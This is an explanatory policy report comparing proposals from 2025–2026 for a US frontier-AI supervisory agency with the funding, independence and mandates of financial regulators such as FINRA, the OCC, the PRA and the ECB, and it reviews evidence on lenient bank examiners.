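# Funding, independence and mandate of an AI supervisory agency modeled on financial regulators

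## What would an AI supervisor modeled on financial regulators be, and who has proposed one?

An AI supervisor is a proposed public authority that would oversee the companies building the most capable AI systems, much as bank regulators oversee large banks. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The supervisor's staff would examine each company continuously, demand confidential internal documents, and decide case by case when to intervene.

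Between 2025 and the summer of 2026, researchers, members of Congress, the US Treasury secretary and several AI developers proposed designs for an AI supervisor. Some are modeled on the government agencies that supervise banks. Others are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers with money from those brokers, under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

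Whoever designs an AI supervisor modeled on financial regulators has to decide who pays for it, how independent it should be, and what its mandate is. A legislature can vote the money, usually each year (an appropriation), or the law can oblige the regulated firms to pay (a levy). Independence is how far the agency can decide individual cases, set rules, keep its leaders and control its budget without instructions from politicians or industry. The mandate is the purpose or purposes that the law sets for it. Financial regulators have made these choices in many different ways over the past century, so their record is an obvious source of evidence. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the United States has thousands of banks and brokers but perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers.

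### What a supervisor can do that a rule-writer or a court cannot

In most regulation, an agency publishes written rules that firms must follow, and courts settle disputes afterwards. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision by two further elements: wide powers for public servants to gather information, and discretion over what to do with it. Bank examinations combine the two.

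Suppose a bank has doubled its lending to office developers within a year while keeping every loan within the written limits. A court can do nothing, since nobody has broken a law or brought a case. A rule-writing agency could cap such lending, but the cap would take months to draft, would bind careful banks along with careless ones, and would give the banks' lawyers a definition to work around. An examiner can ask for the loan files and the credit committee's minutes, interview the head of lending, and learn that the committee has been relying on property valuations commissioned by the borrowers. Although the bank has still broken no rule, she and her superiors can choose to raise the problem informally, demand in writing that the bank get its own valuations, hold up new office loans until it does, or, if the bank stalls, begin formal enforcement.

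Wills describes powers like these as standard for bank supervisors, who review internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, look at new products before launch and require changes when a pattern worries them. Supervision of the biggest banks is continuous. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve kept teams of 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest American bank groups, and the teams spent most of their time on daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports.

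All of this depends on the examiner's willingness to act, which is a weak point of supervision because regulators can be captured. A captured regulator puts the interests of some or all of the firms it regulates above those of the public. In material capture, staff go easy on a firm because they stand to gain, typically through a much better paid job there later. In cultural capture, officials with nothing to gain come to see a firm's problems as its staff do, because they spend every week with clever, well-regarded people there. Supervision is more exposed to both than rule-writing is, because anyone can read a rule that favors an industry, while an examiner's decision to let something go stays in a confidential file. Wills himself counts excessive deference as a weak form of capture, and thinks the danger is greatest where firms can pay staff far more than the public sector can, as they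 generally can in AI.

He recommends supervision only under certain conditions, which he sets out in the longer article behind the essay, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*: no other approach to regulation could reach the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could in fact achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three. The last is the hardest to grant, because bank examiners work with capital ratios and loss histories that both sides accept, and nothing comparable exists for AI models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that benchmarks saturate, results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and a certificate issued at one moment fails for a system that changes afterwards. This seems to be a reason to give supervisors discretion, since nobody yet knows enough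 to write good rules, but equally a reason to fear discretion, since a lenient examiner is hard to catch without an agreed standard of measurement.

### A government agency or an industry body

The straightforward way to build an AI supervisor is to put its examiners on the public payroll, as governments do with bank examiners. The alternative is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's oversight. This legal arrangement is stricter than the self-policing its name suggests.

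FINRA is the main example, and Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains how it shares oversight of brokerage firms with the SEC. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA writes the rules on conduct, record-keeping, fraud and much else, within limits that the SEC sets. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A wholesale revision goes through public comment first and often takes a few months. FINRA examines its more than 3,000 members and can fine or suspend them, or bar a broker for good. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

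In banking the state examines firms directly, while under the FINRA model it mostly oversees the body that examines them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that Congress has used the FINRA model for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. He argues for extending it to AI for two reasons. He puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, which no civil service scale allows, and he doubts that an ordinary agency could revise its rules as fast as the models change.

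Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages: freedom to hire outside the civil service pay scale, a levy on industry, exemption from the usual rulemaking timetable, and industry experts on its technical committees. But he objects that Congress has never done so for a direct regulator. Although none has received all four, several US bank regulators already fund themselves through charges to banks and set their own pay, so the two models differ less than he suggests.

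### The AI bodies that governments already have

Taxpayers fund the three best-known public bodies that test or oversee frontier models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate. Congress funds CAISI through appropriations, and its leaders answer to the Commerce secretary. Developers voluntarily submit models for testing before release, and CAISI has no authority of its own to stop a release. Its legal basis is also weak. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a draft House bill of that name, from June 2026, proposed to write the center into statute and have the Commerce secretary appoint its director.

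The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister and is funded from that department's budget. It too has worked with developers by agreement. Both institutes get some of the information a bank examiner would, but only because the companies allow it, and they have none of an examiner's authority.

The EU AI Office comes closer to a supervisor. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which funds it from the EU budget. It oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine the companies that provide them. But the Office is not separate from the Commission, since it has no board or levy of its own. Thomas notes that the law also leaves much of the technical standard-setting to private bodies in which industry participants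 hold most of the seats.

### From Wills's essay to the company papers of June 2026

Wills made the academic case for the government model in 2025. Under his proposal, a legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The supervisors would start gently, with regular reports from the companies, and would pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. They would also learn about models that companies used internally without disclosing them. In the essay, Wills focuses on the agency's powers and leaves open who would fund it and how independent it should be from elected politicians.

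Thomas began the first of his two articles, published on 29 April 2026, with the effects of competition. Anthropic had recently given up a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals pressed ahead, and OpenAI had shortened its pre-release testing. A company that takes more care releases later and loses customers. Compulsory membership in a single rule-making body would remove that disadvantage by holding every developer to the same standard, and a statute could protect the companies from antitrust suits for agreeing on it. Thomas proposed to build this body on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI then belonged. Developers' fees would fund it, and a new federal agency would have the final say over its rules.

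At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Three developers published their own plans the same month, and the plans differ on the two elements that define supervision.

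OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it by appropriation, and have its director report to the Commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. Once CAISI has the staff, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could make recommendations but could not approve or block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline for lack of people or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The proposal would thus give the government a right to information but leave the release decision to the developer. The deadline clause also makes the scheme depend on CAISI's budget, because if Congress underfunded the agency, it would miss its deadlines and models would be released without evaluation.

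Anthropic (2026) proposes stronger powers but is vaguer about the institution that would hold them. Its framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An unnamed government agency would receive reports and could seek penalties. Anthropic lists several options for blocking dangerous models. The agency might be able to prohibit further releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use, or it might have to go to court for every remedy. Another option would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk and require it to point to one of four listed violations,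 such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. This would leave the agency less room for judgment than the examiner in the bank example, who acted although the bank had broken no rule. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) dates the plan to 10 June and reports its condition that Congress should not override state AI laws without a rigorous federal law to replace them.

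Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, along the lines of FINRA. Walker (2026) introduced the paper on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Industry would fund the organization, independent directors and company representatives would share its board, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department might oversee it. It would set standards and receive yearly audits of whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework, with audits of the models themselves to come later. The most important difference from bank supervision is that auditors would work from predefined, standardized sets of documents, which Google wants in order to protect trade secrets. Developers could therefore predict what auditors would ask for, whereas a bank examiner's main advantage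 is that the bank cannot predict her next request.

### The release restrictions and the proposals of July

Meanwhile, the US government had begun to intervene without any of these institutions. In June, after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from the company's best systems. Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, which made significant changes to its Sol model before releasing it. According to Claims Journal, both companies called the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, and industry leaders complained that the government was improvising. Officials lifted both sets of restrictions after informal negotiations.

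The episode explains much of the sudden enthusiasm for a regulator, but not all of it, since OpenAI had published its plan before the restrictions. Export controls are an imprecise way to judge model safety. They gave developers no agreed test that a model could pass and no settled procedure for disputing the result. A standing body would provide both, which is a respectable reason to want one. But it also means that some of the strongest support for an AI supervisor came from companies seeking relief from less predictable controls, which a designer worried about regulatory capture should consider.

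On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known version of the FINRA idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body under federal oversight whose money would "likely mostly come from industry", with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger were serious enough. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body working before the end of the year.

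Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Trump had not yet seen it. According to Claims Journal, the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards, but its funding, its tests and the SEC's precise role were undecided. Thomas, who favors the FINRA model, acknowledges that the SEC has more experience than any other agency in overseeing self-regulatory organizations, but notes that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

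The heads of the leading companies did not all agree. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Hassabis's plan with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Amodei's proposal was firmer than the options in Anthropic's June framework.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who between them have worked for the National Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and civil-society groups on technology, objected to leaving a single industry-funded body in charge of everything and proposed splitting the task. Only money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and research institutes and public-purpose nonprofits would run the evaluations. Agreements with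 the companies would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access to their models, including those never released outside the company, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They also warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the most attractive espionage targets in the world. Finance never faced this difficulty, because no FINRA examination has turned up anything that was itself a national security asset.

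On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, having developed it from the June draft. The bill follows neither financial model exactly. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce secretary, and sort developers by size. Developers count as "large" if, over three years, they have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to register, publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. "Very large" developers, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private examiner licensed by the Under Secretary.

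This bill gives the examiner's powers to the private verifier, which could demand access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those behind models that the developer uses only internally. The verifier would have to report to the government and the developer at least every six months. The Under Secretary would control the verifier through its license, which regulations must allow the Under Secretary to revoke if, for instance, the verifier loses its independence from the industry. The government would thus oversee a private supervisor, as it does with FINRA, but there would be several verifiers and each very large developer would choose its own. Under the bill's unusual definition of adequate safety, a developer has done enough when the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk by harm on the scale of more than 50 people dead or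 seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The official in charge would therefore have to weigh innovation against safety from the start.

Thomas set out a more detailed plan on 30 July. He now preferred to build the overseer out of CAISI, inside the Commerce Department, rather than create the new agency he had wanted in April. He reasoned that formal independence no longer served a purpose because presidents could now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The private board under the overseer would have to provide the protection from politics. He also dropped the permanent board seat for every company and moved the levy from the developers to the firms that sell them computing power.

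The table compares the proposals on the three choices. "Not stated" means that the document's description of the body does not cover that choice.

| Proposal | Who pays | Independence | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | The most serious risks from frontier AI |
| Thomas, April 2026 | Fees from developers | Private board of company and independent directors; new federal agency has final say | Catastrophic risks |
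| OpenAI, June 2026 | Appropriation | Director reports to a cabinet-level official | Severe risks to national security and public safety; advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Agency: not stated. Evaluators: public money or a pooled fund | Agency not named; courts and listed violations could limit its discretion | Four listed catastrophic risks |
| Google, June 2026 | Industry | Mixed private board; choice of overseeing department left open | Safety and security, balanced against innovation and speed to market |
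| Hassabis, July 2026 | Mostly industry | Board includes independent experts; federal overseer not named | Testing for national security and other high-risk capabilities |
| Bessent plan, July 2026 | Unsettled | Would report to the SEC | Vetting the safety of models; details unsettled |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' fees cover the register | Commerce secretary appoints the Under Secretary | Catastrophic risk, weighed against a model's benefits |
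| Thomas, July 2026 | Charge on providers of computing power | Private board that only its own members can remove; overseer in the Commerce Department | Catastrophic risks |

The proposals for industry bodies give the most detail about funding, and they all take the same approach. Of the proposals for a government agency, only OpenAI's fully specifies the funding, which would come from appropriations and leave the agency dependent on Congress every year. No one on this list has proposed a government supervisor funded entirely by a levy, the most obvious model from banking.

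### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

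The White House meanwhile settled on voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier safety. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bet on self-policing. Participating companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. A supervisory regime could include several of these measures, but a voluntary accord does not give anyone the legal power to demand information or act on it. In October the president added a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its first task is to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

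Some states have moved faster. According to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), California passed a law in September to certify independent AI evaluators, and New York in November began registering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's new AI office also raises the question of a levy.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November some of his incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

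## How are financial supervisors paid?

Levies on supervised firms are common in banking. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) all charge the banks they supervise. The Federal Reserve pays its examiners out of its earnings as a central bank. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects fees but can spend only what Congress allows. Congress funds the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and swaps trading, through an appropriation.

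An agency's independence depends more on who can cut its budget than on where the money comes from. The SEC's fees cover its whole budget, but it still closes in a government shutdown, as the taxpayer-funded CFTC does.

### Dividing a budget among firms

The simplest levy starts from a budget and splits it in proportion to some measure of each firm's size, called the charging base. If B is the budget, x the firm's own size and X the combined size of all the firms, then

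fee = B × (x / X)

A bank with 5% of the industry's deposits pays 5% of the agency's budget. The fees always add up to the budget, so the agency earns nothing extra in a boom. If a firm leaves, the others cover its share.

The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, needs £345.3 million for the year from March 2026, according to the Bank's 2026/27 fee statement. Of this, £329.2 million comes from annual fees. The PRA first divides those fees among types of firm, according to how much work it expects each type to need. The 655 deposit-takers owe £206.4 million between them. They are charged on their "modified eligible liabilities", broadly their deposits, which total £4,198 billion. That comes to about £49 for every £1 million, so a bank with £100 billion of these liabilities would owe about £4.9 million if fees were strictly proportional. In practice, the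 PRA shifts more of the charge onto the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

The PRA adjusts its fee rate to fit its budget. The Bank of England's *Regulated fees and levies* (2026), the April consultation on PRA fees, proposed cutting the rate for deposit-takers by 7% because their combined liabilities had grown by 6% and the part of the budget they fund had shrunk by 2%.

The Bank's board, known as the Court, approves its spending plans. For 2026/27 it limited growth in the Bank's core levies to the rate of consumer price inflation. The PRA then writes the fee rates into its rulebook after a public consultation, which this year drew no responses. Parliament does not vote on the amount and could cut it only by changing the law.

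Any surplus goes back to the firms. The PRA had £2.0 million left over from 2025/26 and is crediting it against their next fees. Of that, £1.5 million came from fines, which the PRA may keep only to cover certain enforcement costs. The rest of any fine goes to the UK Treasury, and a fined firm gets no share of that year's rebate from fines. The PRA therefore cannot increase its budget by imposing more fines.

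The ECB, which directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks and oversees national supervision of the rest, bills banks after it has spent the money. The ECB's *Total annual fees* lists €690.0 million for 2025, levied in the second quarter of 2026. Significant banks paid €659.1 million of this. Because the bill equals actual costs, no surplus can build up, and small corrections (€245,194 for 2025) go into the next total.

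Within each of the two categories, every bank pays a minimum fee plus a variable amount that, as the ECB explains, depends on its importance and risk profile. The measures are total assets and total risk exposure, with equal weight. Leaving aside a discount for smaller banks, if m is the minimum fee, n the number of banks, and a and r the bank's shares of the category's assets and risk exposure, then

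fee = m + (B − n × m) × (a + r) / 2

Two banks of the same size can pay the ECB different fees if one takes more risk. The ECB sets its own budget, but EU law forbids it to collect more in fees than it spends on supervision. The European Parliament can question the ECB about this spending but has no vote on it. Cutting the budget from outside the ECB would require amending the EU regulation on bank supervision, and every member state would have to agree.

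### The OCC starts from the rates

The OCC, a bureau of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. It reverses the British procedure by publishing a schedule of rates on bank assets and collecting whatever these assessments yield. The agency expected to collect $1.09 billion in assessments in fiscal 2026 and spend $1.20 billion, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. It receives no appropriation. The law gives the Comptroller, the presidential appointee who runs the agency, power to set the assessments and sole authority over how to spend them.

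The agency also keeps what it does not spend. At the end of September 2025 it held $1.76 billion in unspent funds, enough to cover nearly eighteen months of its costs. The PRA's leftover £2.0 million would cover about two days of its own costs.

Such a reserve protects the OCC from a bad year in banking and from a hostile Congress, but the Comptroller can still shrink the agency. The OCC planned to cut its staff by about a fifth, from the equivalent of 3,482 full-time employees in fiscal 2025 to 2,767 in 2026, and did not need a vote in Congress to do so. In August 2025 it also announced its fifth reduction in assessments since 2017 (OCC, 2025).

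A sixth followed on 1 December 2026. The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* lowers the main rates by 25% from January. The agency says that it has become more efficient and that its surplus had been outgrowing its needs, although its earlier budget estimate had the surplus shrinking slightly in 2026. American banks can choose between federal and state charters, and the agency also hopes that lower rates will attract new entrants to the federal system.

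If bank assets stayed flat, the new rates would bring in about $816 million in fiscal 2027, and interest and other income would add about $79 million. The OCC provisionally plans to spend $1.15 billion that year, which would leave a gap of roughly $250 million. It could cover an annual gap of that size from its reserve for nearly seven years, or close it by shrinking further.

### What two banks owe

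Until 31 December 2026, banks pay the rates in the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025). The schedule works like income tax brackets. Twice a year a bank pays a fixed amount for its assets up to the bottom of its bracket, plus a percentage of everything above:

half-year fee = amount at the bottom of the bracket + marginal rate × (assets − bottom of the bracket)

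A mid-sized bank with $30 billion in assets falls in the bracket that begins at $20 billion. It pays $645,293 for the first $20 billion plus 0.0028182% of the remaining $10 billion, or $281,820, so it owes $927,113 for the half-year. The table shows the same calculation for a bank with $2 trillion. Both fees are for the largest national bank in a group. The OCC gives the group's other banks a 12% discount.

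| Half-year assessment | $30 billion bank | $2 trillion bank |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of bracket | $20 billion | $250 billion |
| Fee at that point | $645,293 | $7,031,393 |
| Marginal rate per $1 million above it | $28.18 | $27.45 |
| Charge on the excess | $281,820 | $48,032,250 |
| **Total, well-rated bank** | **$927,113** | **$55,063,643** |
| Average per $1 million of assets | $30.90 | $27.53 |
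| Total if rated 3 | $1,390,670 | $58,579,340 |
| Total if rated 4 or 5 | $1,854,226 | $62,095,036 |
| Well-rated bank at 2027 rates | $695,335 | $41,297,732 |

The large bank has 67 times the assets and pays 59 times the fee. Most of the discount for size comes at much lower asset levels. The marginal rate starts at $82 per $1 million for assets just above $2 million, falls to $30 by $6 billion, and hardly changes above $20 billion. A bank with $100 million in assets pays $8,846, more than three times as much per dollar of assets as the large bank. This is reasonable if every examination has some fixed cost, but it does burden small banks.

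The surcharge depends on the confidential rating that examiners give each bank, from 1 (best) to 5. A bank rated 3 pays 50% more and a bank rated 4 or 5 pays double, because weak banks take up more of the examiners' time. In September 2025, 93% of the OCC's banks were rated 1 or 2 and would have owed no surcharge.

But the surcharge applies only to the fee on a bank's first $250 billion of assets. The worst rating doubles the $30 billion bank's bill and adds less than 13% to the $2 trillion bank's. The OCC says the surcharge is meant to recover the cost of extra supervision, but it is hard to see why a very large failing bank would need so small a percentage increase in supervision. The surcharge also gives the largest banks, which matter most, the weakest incentive to be well run.

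### Living off a central bank's income

The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and many state-chartered banks, earns interest on a large portfolio of government and mortgage bonds. Its Board of Governors sets its own budget and approves those of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. In the mid-2020s the Board spent around $1 billion a year and the Reserve Banks around $6 billion. Supervision accounted for only part of each figure. Congress does not vote on these budgets and could reduce them only by changing the law. After covering expenses and keeping a small capped reserve, the Federal Reserve sends its profit to the US Treasury.

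The Fed's funding continues even when it loses money. From late 2022 it paid out more interest than it earned, and it lost more than $100 billion in 2023 alone. It kept paying its examiners and recorded the losses as a sum to recover from future profits before it resumed payments to the Treasury. Ordinary agencies have no bond portfolio and could not do this, and neither could an AI supervisor. It could have this kind of funding only if Congress gave it a claim on the Fed's income, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

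The Fed's supervision fees would be easier to copy. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Fed has had to bill the largest bank groups for the cost of supervising them, but it passes the money to the Treasury. The industry therefore bears the cost, while the Fed's budget does not depend on the banks that pay.

### Money that Congress votes

Congress decides each year how much the SEC may spend, and allowed about $2.15 billion for fiscal 2025. The SEC must then set a fee on securities sales to raise the same amount. The rate is essentially that amount divided by the expected dollar value of sales. Stock exchanges and FINRA pay the fee and pass it on to brokers, who generally pass it on to investors. A firm's share therefore depends on trading volume, not on how much supervision it needs.

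The SEC collects fees on securities trades, but heavy trading does not increase its budget because it cannot spend any excess without permission from Congress. By May 2025 it had collected enough for the year, and it lowered the fee rate to zero.

The CFTC lacks even this link to its industry. Congress gave it $365 million from general revenue for fiscal 2025, and unspent money eventually lapses. Presidents of both parties have proposed user fees, but Congress has never agreed to them.

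When appropriations lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, the SEC and the CFTC each furloughed about nine in ten of their staff, while bank examiners at the OCC and the Fed kept working. An AI supervisor funded like the SEC would have had hardly anyone to examine a new model during those six weeks. But annual appropriations also make elected legislators review the agency's spending every year, and they can punish poor work. The OCC's staff cuts show that an agency outside the appropriations process can still shrink quickly, with less public argument.

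### The Basel standard for resources

The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from the main financial centers agree on international standards, does not choose among these methods. Its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) are the de facto minimum standards for bank supervisors, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use them to assess countries. The committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) sets out the 29 principles and their tests. The second principle covers resources, along with independence and accountability.

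The principle requires adequate resources and a budget process that does not undermine the supervisor's autonomy. The budget has to pay for enough staff, with skills that match the risks and importance of the banks they examine, and for salaries that attract and keep them. It must also cover outside experts, training, technology and visits to the banks. The principle sets no minimum budget or staffing ratio, so assessors have to judge what is adequate. Funding from a levy, a central bank's profits or an appropriation could meet the principle, but could fail it if whoever controls the size of the budget used that control to influence how the supervisor treats particular banks.

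The last table shows who controls the money at each of the six authorities.

| Method and authority | Latest budget given above | Who sets the total | Who sets each firm's share | Who can cut it | What happens to a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy: PRA | £345.3 million, 2026/27 | Bank of England's Court | PRA, through its rules | The Court; Parliament by new law | Returns to firms |
| Levy: ECB | €690.0 million, 2025 | ECB, up to actual cost | ECB, by size and risk | ECB; member states unanimously | None arises, because fees follow costs |
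| Levy: OCC | $1.20 billion, fiscal 2026 | Comptroller | Comptroller, through the fee schedule | Comptroller; Congress by new law | Stays with the OCC |
| Central bank income: Federal Reserve | About $7 billion a year, mostly for other work | Board of Governors | No firm funds it; the Board bills large groups for the Treasury | The Board; Congress by new law | Goes to the Treasury |
| Fees within an appropriation: SEC | About $2.15 billion, fiscal 2025 | Congress, yearly | SEC sets a rate on sales under a statutory formula | Congress, yearly | SEC cannot spend it without Congress |
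| Appropriation: CFTC | $365 million, fiscal 2025 | Congress, yearly | Firms pay nothing | Congress, yearly | Lapses |

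## Does being paid by industry make a supervisor lenient?

A supervisor funded by industry fees has a reason to please the firms that pay them. Defenders of levies answer that public funding is also risky, because regulated firms lobby the legislators who set the budget, and an agency that annoys the firms may end up with too little money to do its job. According to the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Funding*, a reference page on utility regulation, a funding method has to supply enough money without distorting the regulator's decisions. Critics of levies fear distortion, but critics of appropriations can fear both distortion and underfunding, since a legislature can cut the budget to punish a decision it dislikes.

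American bank supervisors get their money in several ways, which should make them useful for testing these arguments. But banks can choose their supervisor, so a simple comparison of strict and lenient agencies is misleading. If the banks under a fee-funded agency fail more often, the agency may have been lenient with them, or reckless banks may have chosen it.

### Two sets of examiners at the same bank

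*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using the way American law schedules bank examinations. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) otherwise. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns examining the bank every twelve months, or every eighteen if the bank is smaller. They apply the same rules and give the same kind of confidential rating, from 1 to 5. Because whose turn it is doesn't depend on the bank's condition, a consistent difference between state and federal ratings must come from the examiners.

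Federal examiners were consistently stricter than state examiners. In examinations from 1996 to 2010, they made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made 38%. The paper describes this as almost twice as many, but the ratio is closer to 1.6. The ratio was higher at banks that the Federal Reserve shared with the states, where the Fed made 73% of the downgrades. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

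When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, but they did not lend less. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before a federal visit, which would make the measured gap in ratings smaller than the true one.

In the study's interpretation, state examiners were more likely to have been too soft than federal examiners too harsh, because leniency went together with bank failure. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed and in states where banks were slower to repay their bailout money after the 2008 crisis. Within individual banks, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in the past gap between the two ratings raised the likelihood of later severe distress by 40%. This held after accounting for the bank's average rating and for how much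 its examiners disagreed in either direction.

These are correlations, and the paper acknowledges that reading them as causal would require assumptions about why some states are more lenient than others. The 1994 reform provides some further support. Before it, state-chartered banks faced both examiners every time. Once the examiners began to alternate, these banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed, and the banks held slightly less capital.

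The banks in the study were also small and healthy. Only those rated 1 or 2 could join the rotation, and in 1996 their average assets were about $95 million in the group shared with the FDIC and $160 million in the group shared with the Fed. A state official who goes easy on a local employer of that size is in a rather different position from one who supervises one of the most valuable companies in the world.

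### What explained the leniency

The best predictor of state leniency was the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, its examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. A one-standard-deviation fall in house price growth added about 20%. State officials seem to have been reluctant to crack down on banks when jobs and credit were already scarce, which is also when banks are most likely to be in trouble.

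Some kinds of resources also mattered. States that devoted more of their budgets to training were closer to the federal standard, as were states with more experienced examiners. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the budget per dollar of assets supervised made a clear difference. A supervisor could therefore have a generous budget and still be lenient if its examiners were poorly trained or inexperienced.

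The study also looked for signs of capture. Leniency was unrelated to a state's record of convicting officials for corruption, and lenient states did not have more examiners leaving for jobs in finance. States where the legislature controlled the banking department's money appeared more lenient, which would fit the argument against appropriations, but this effect disappeared when all the measures were considered together.

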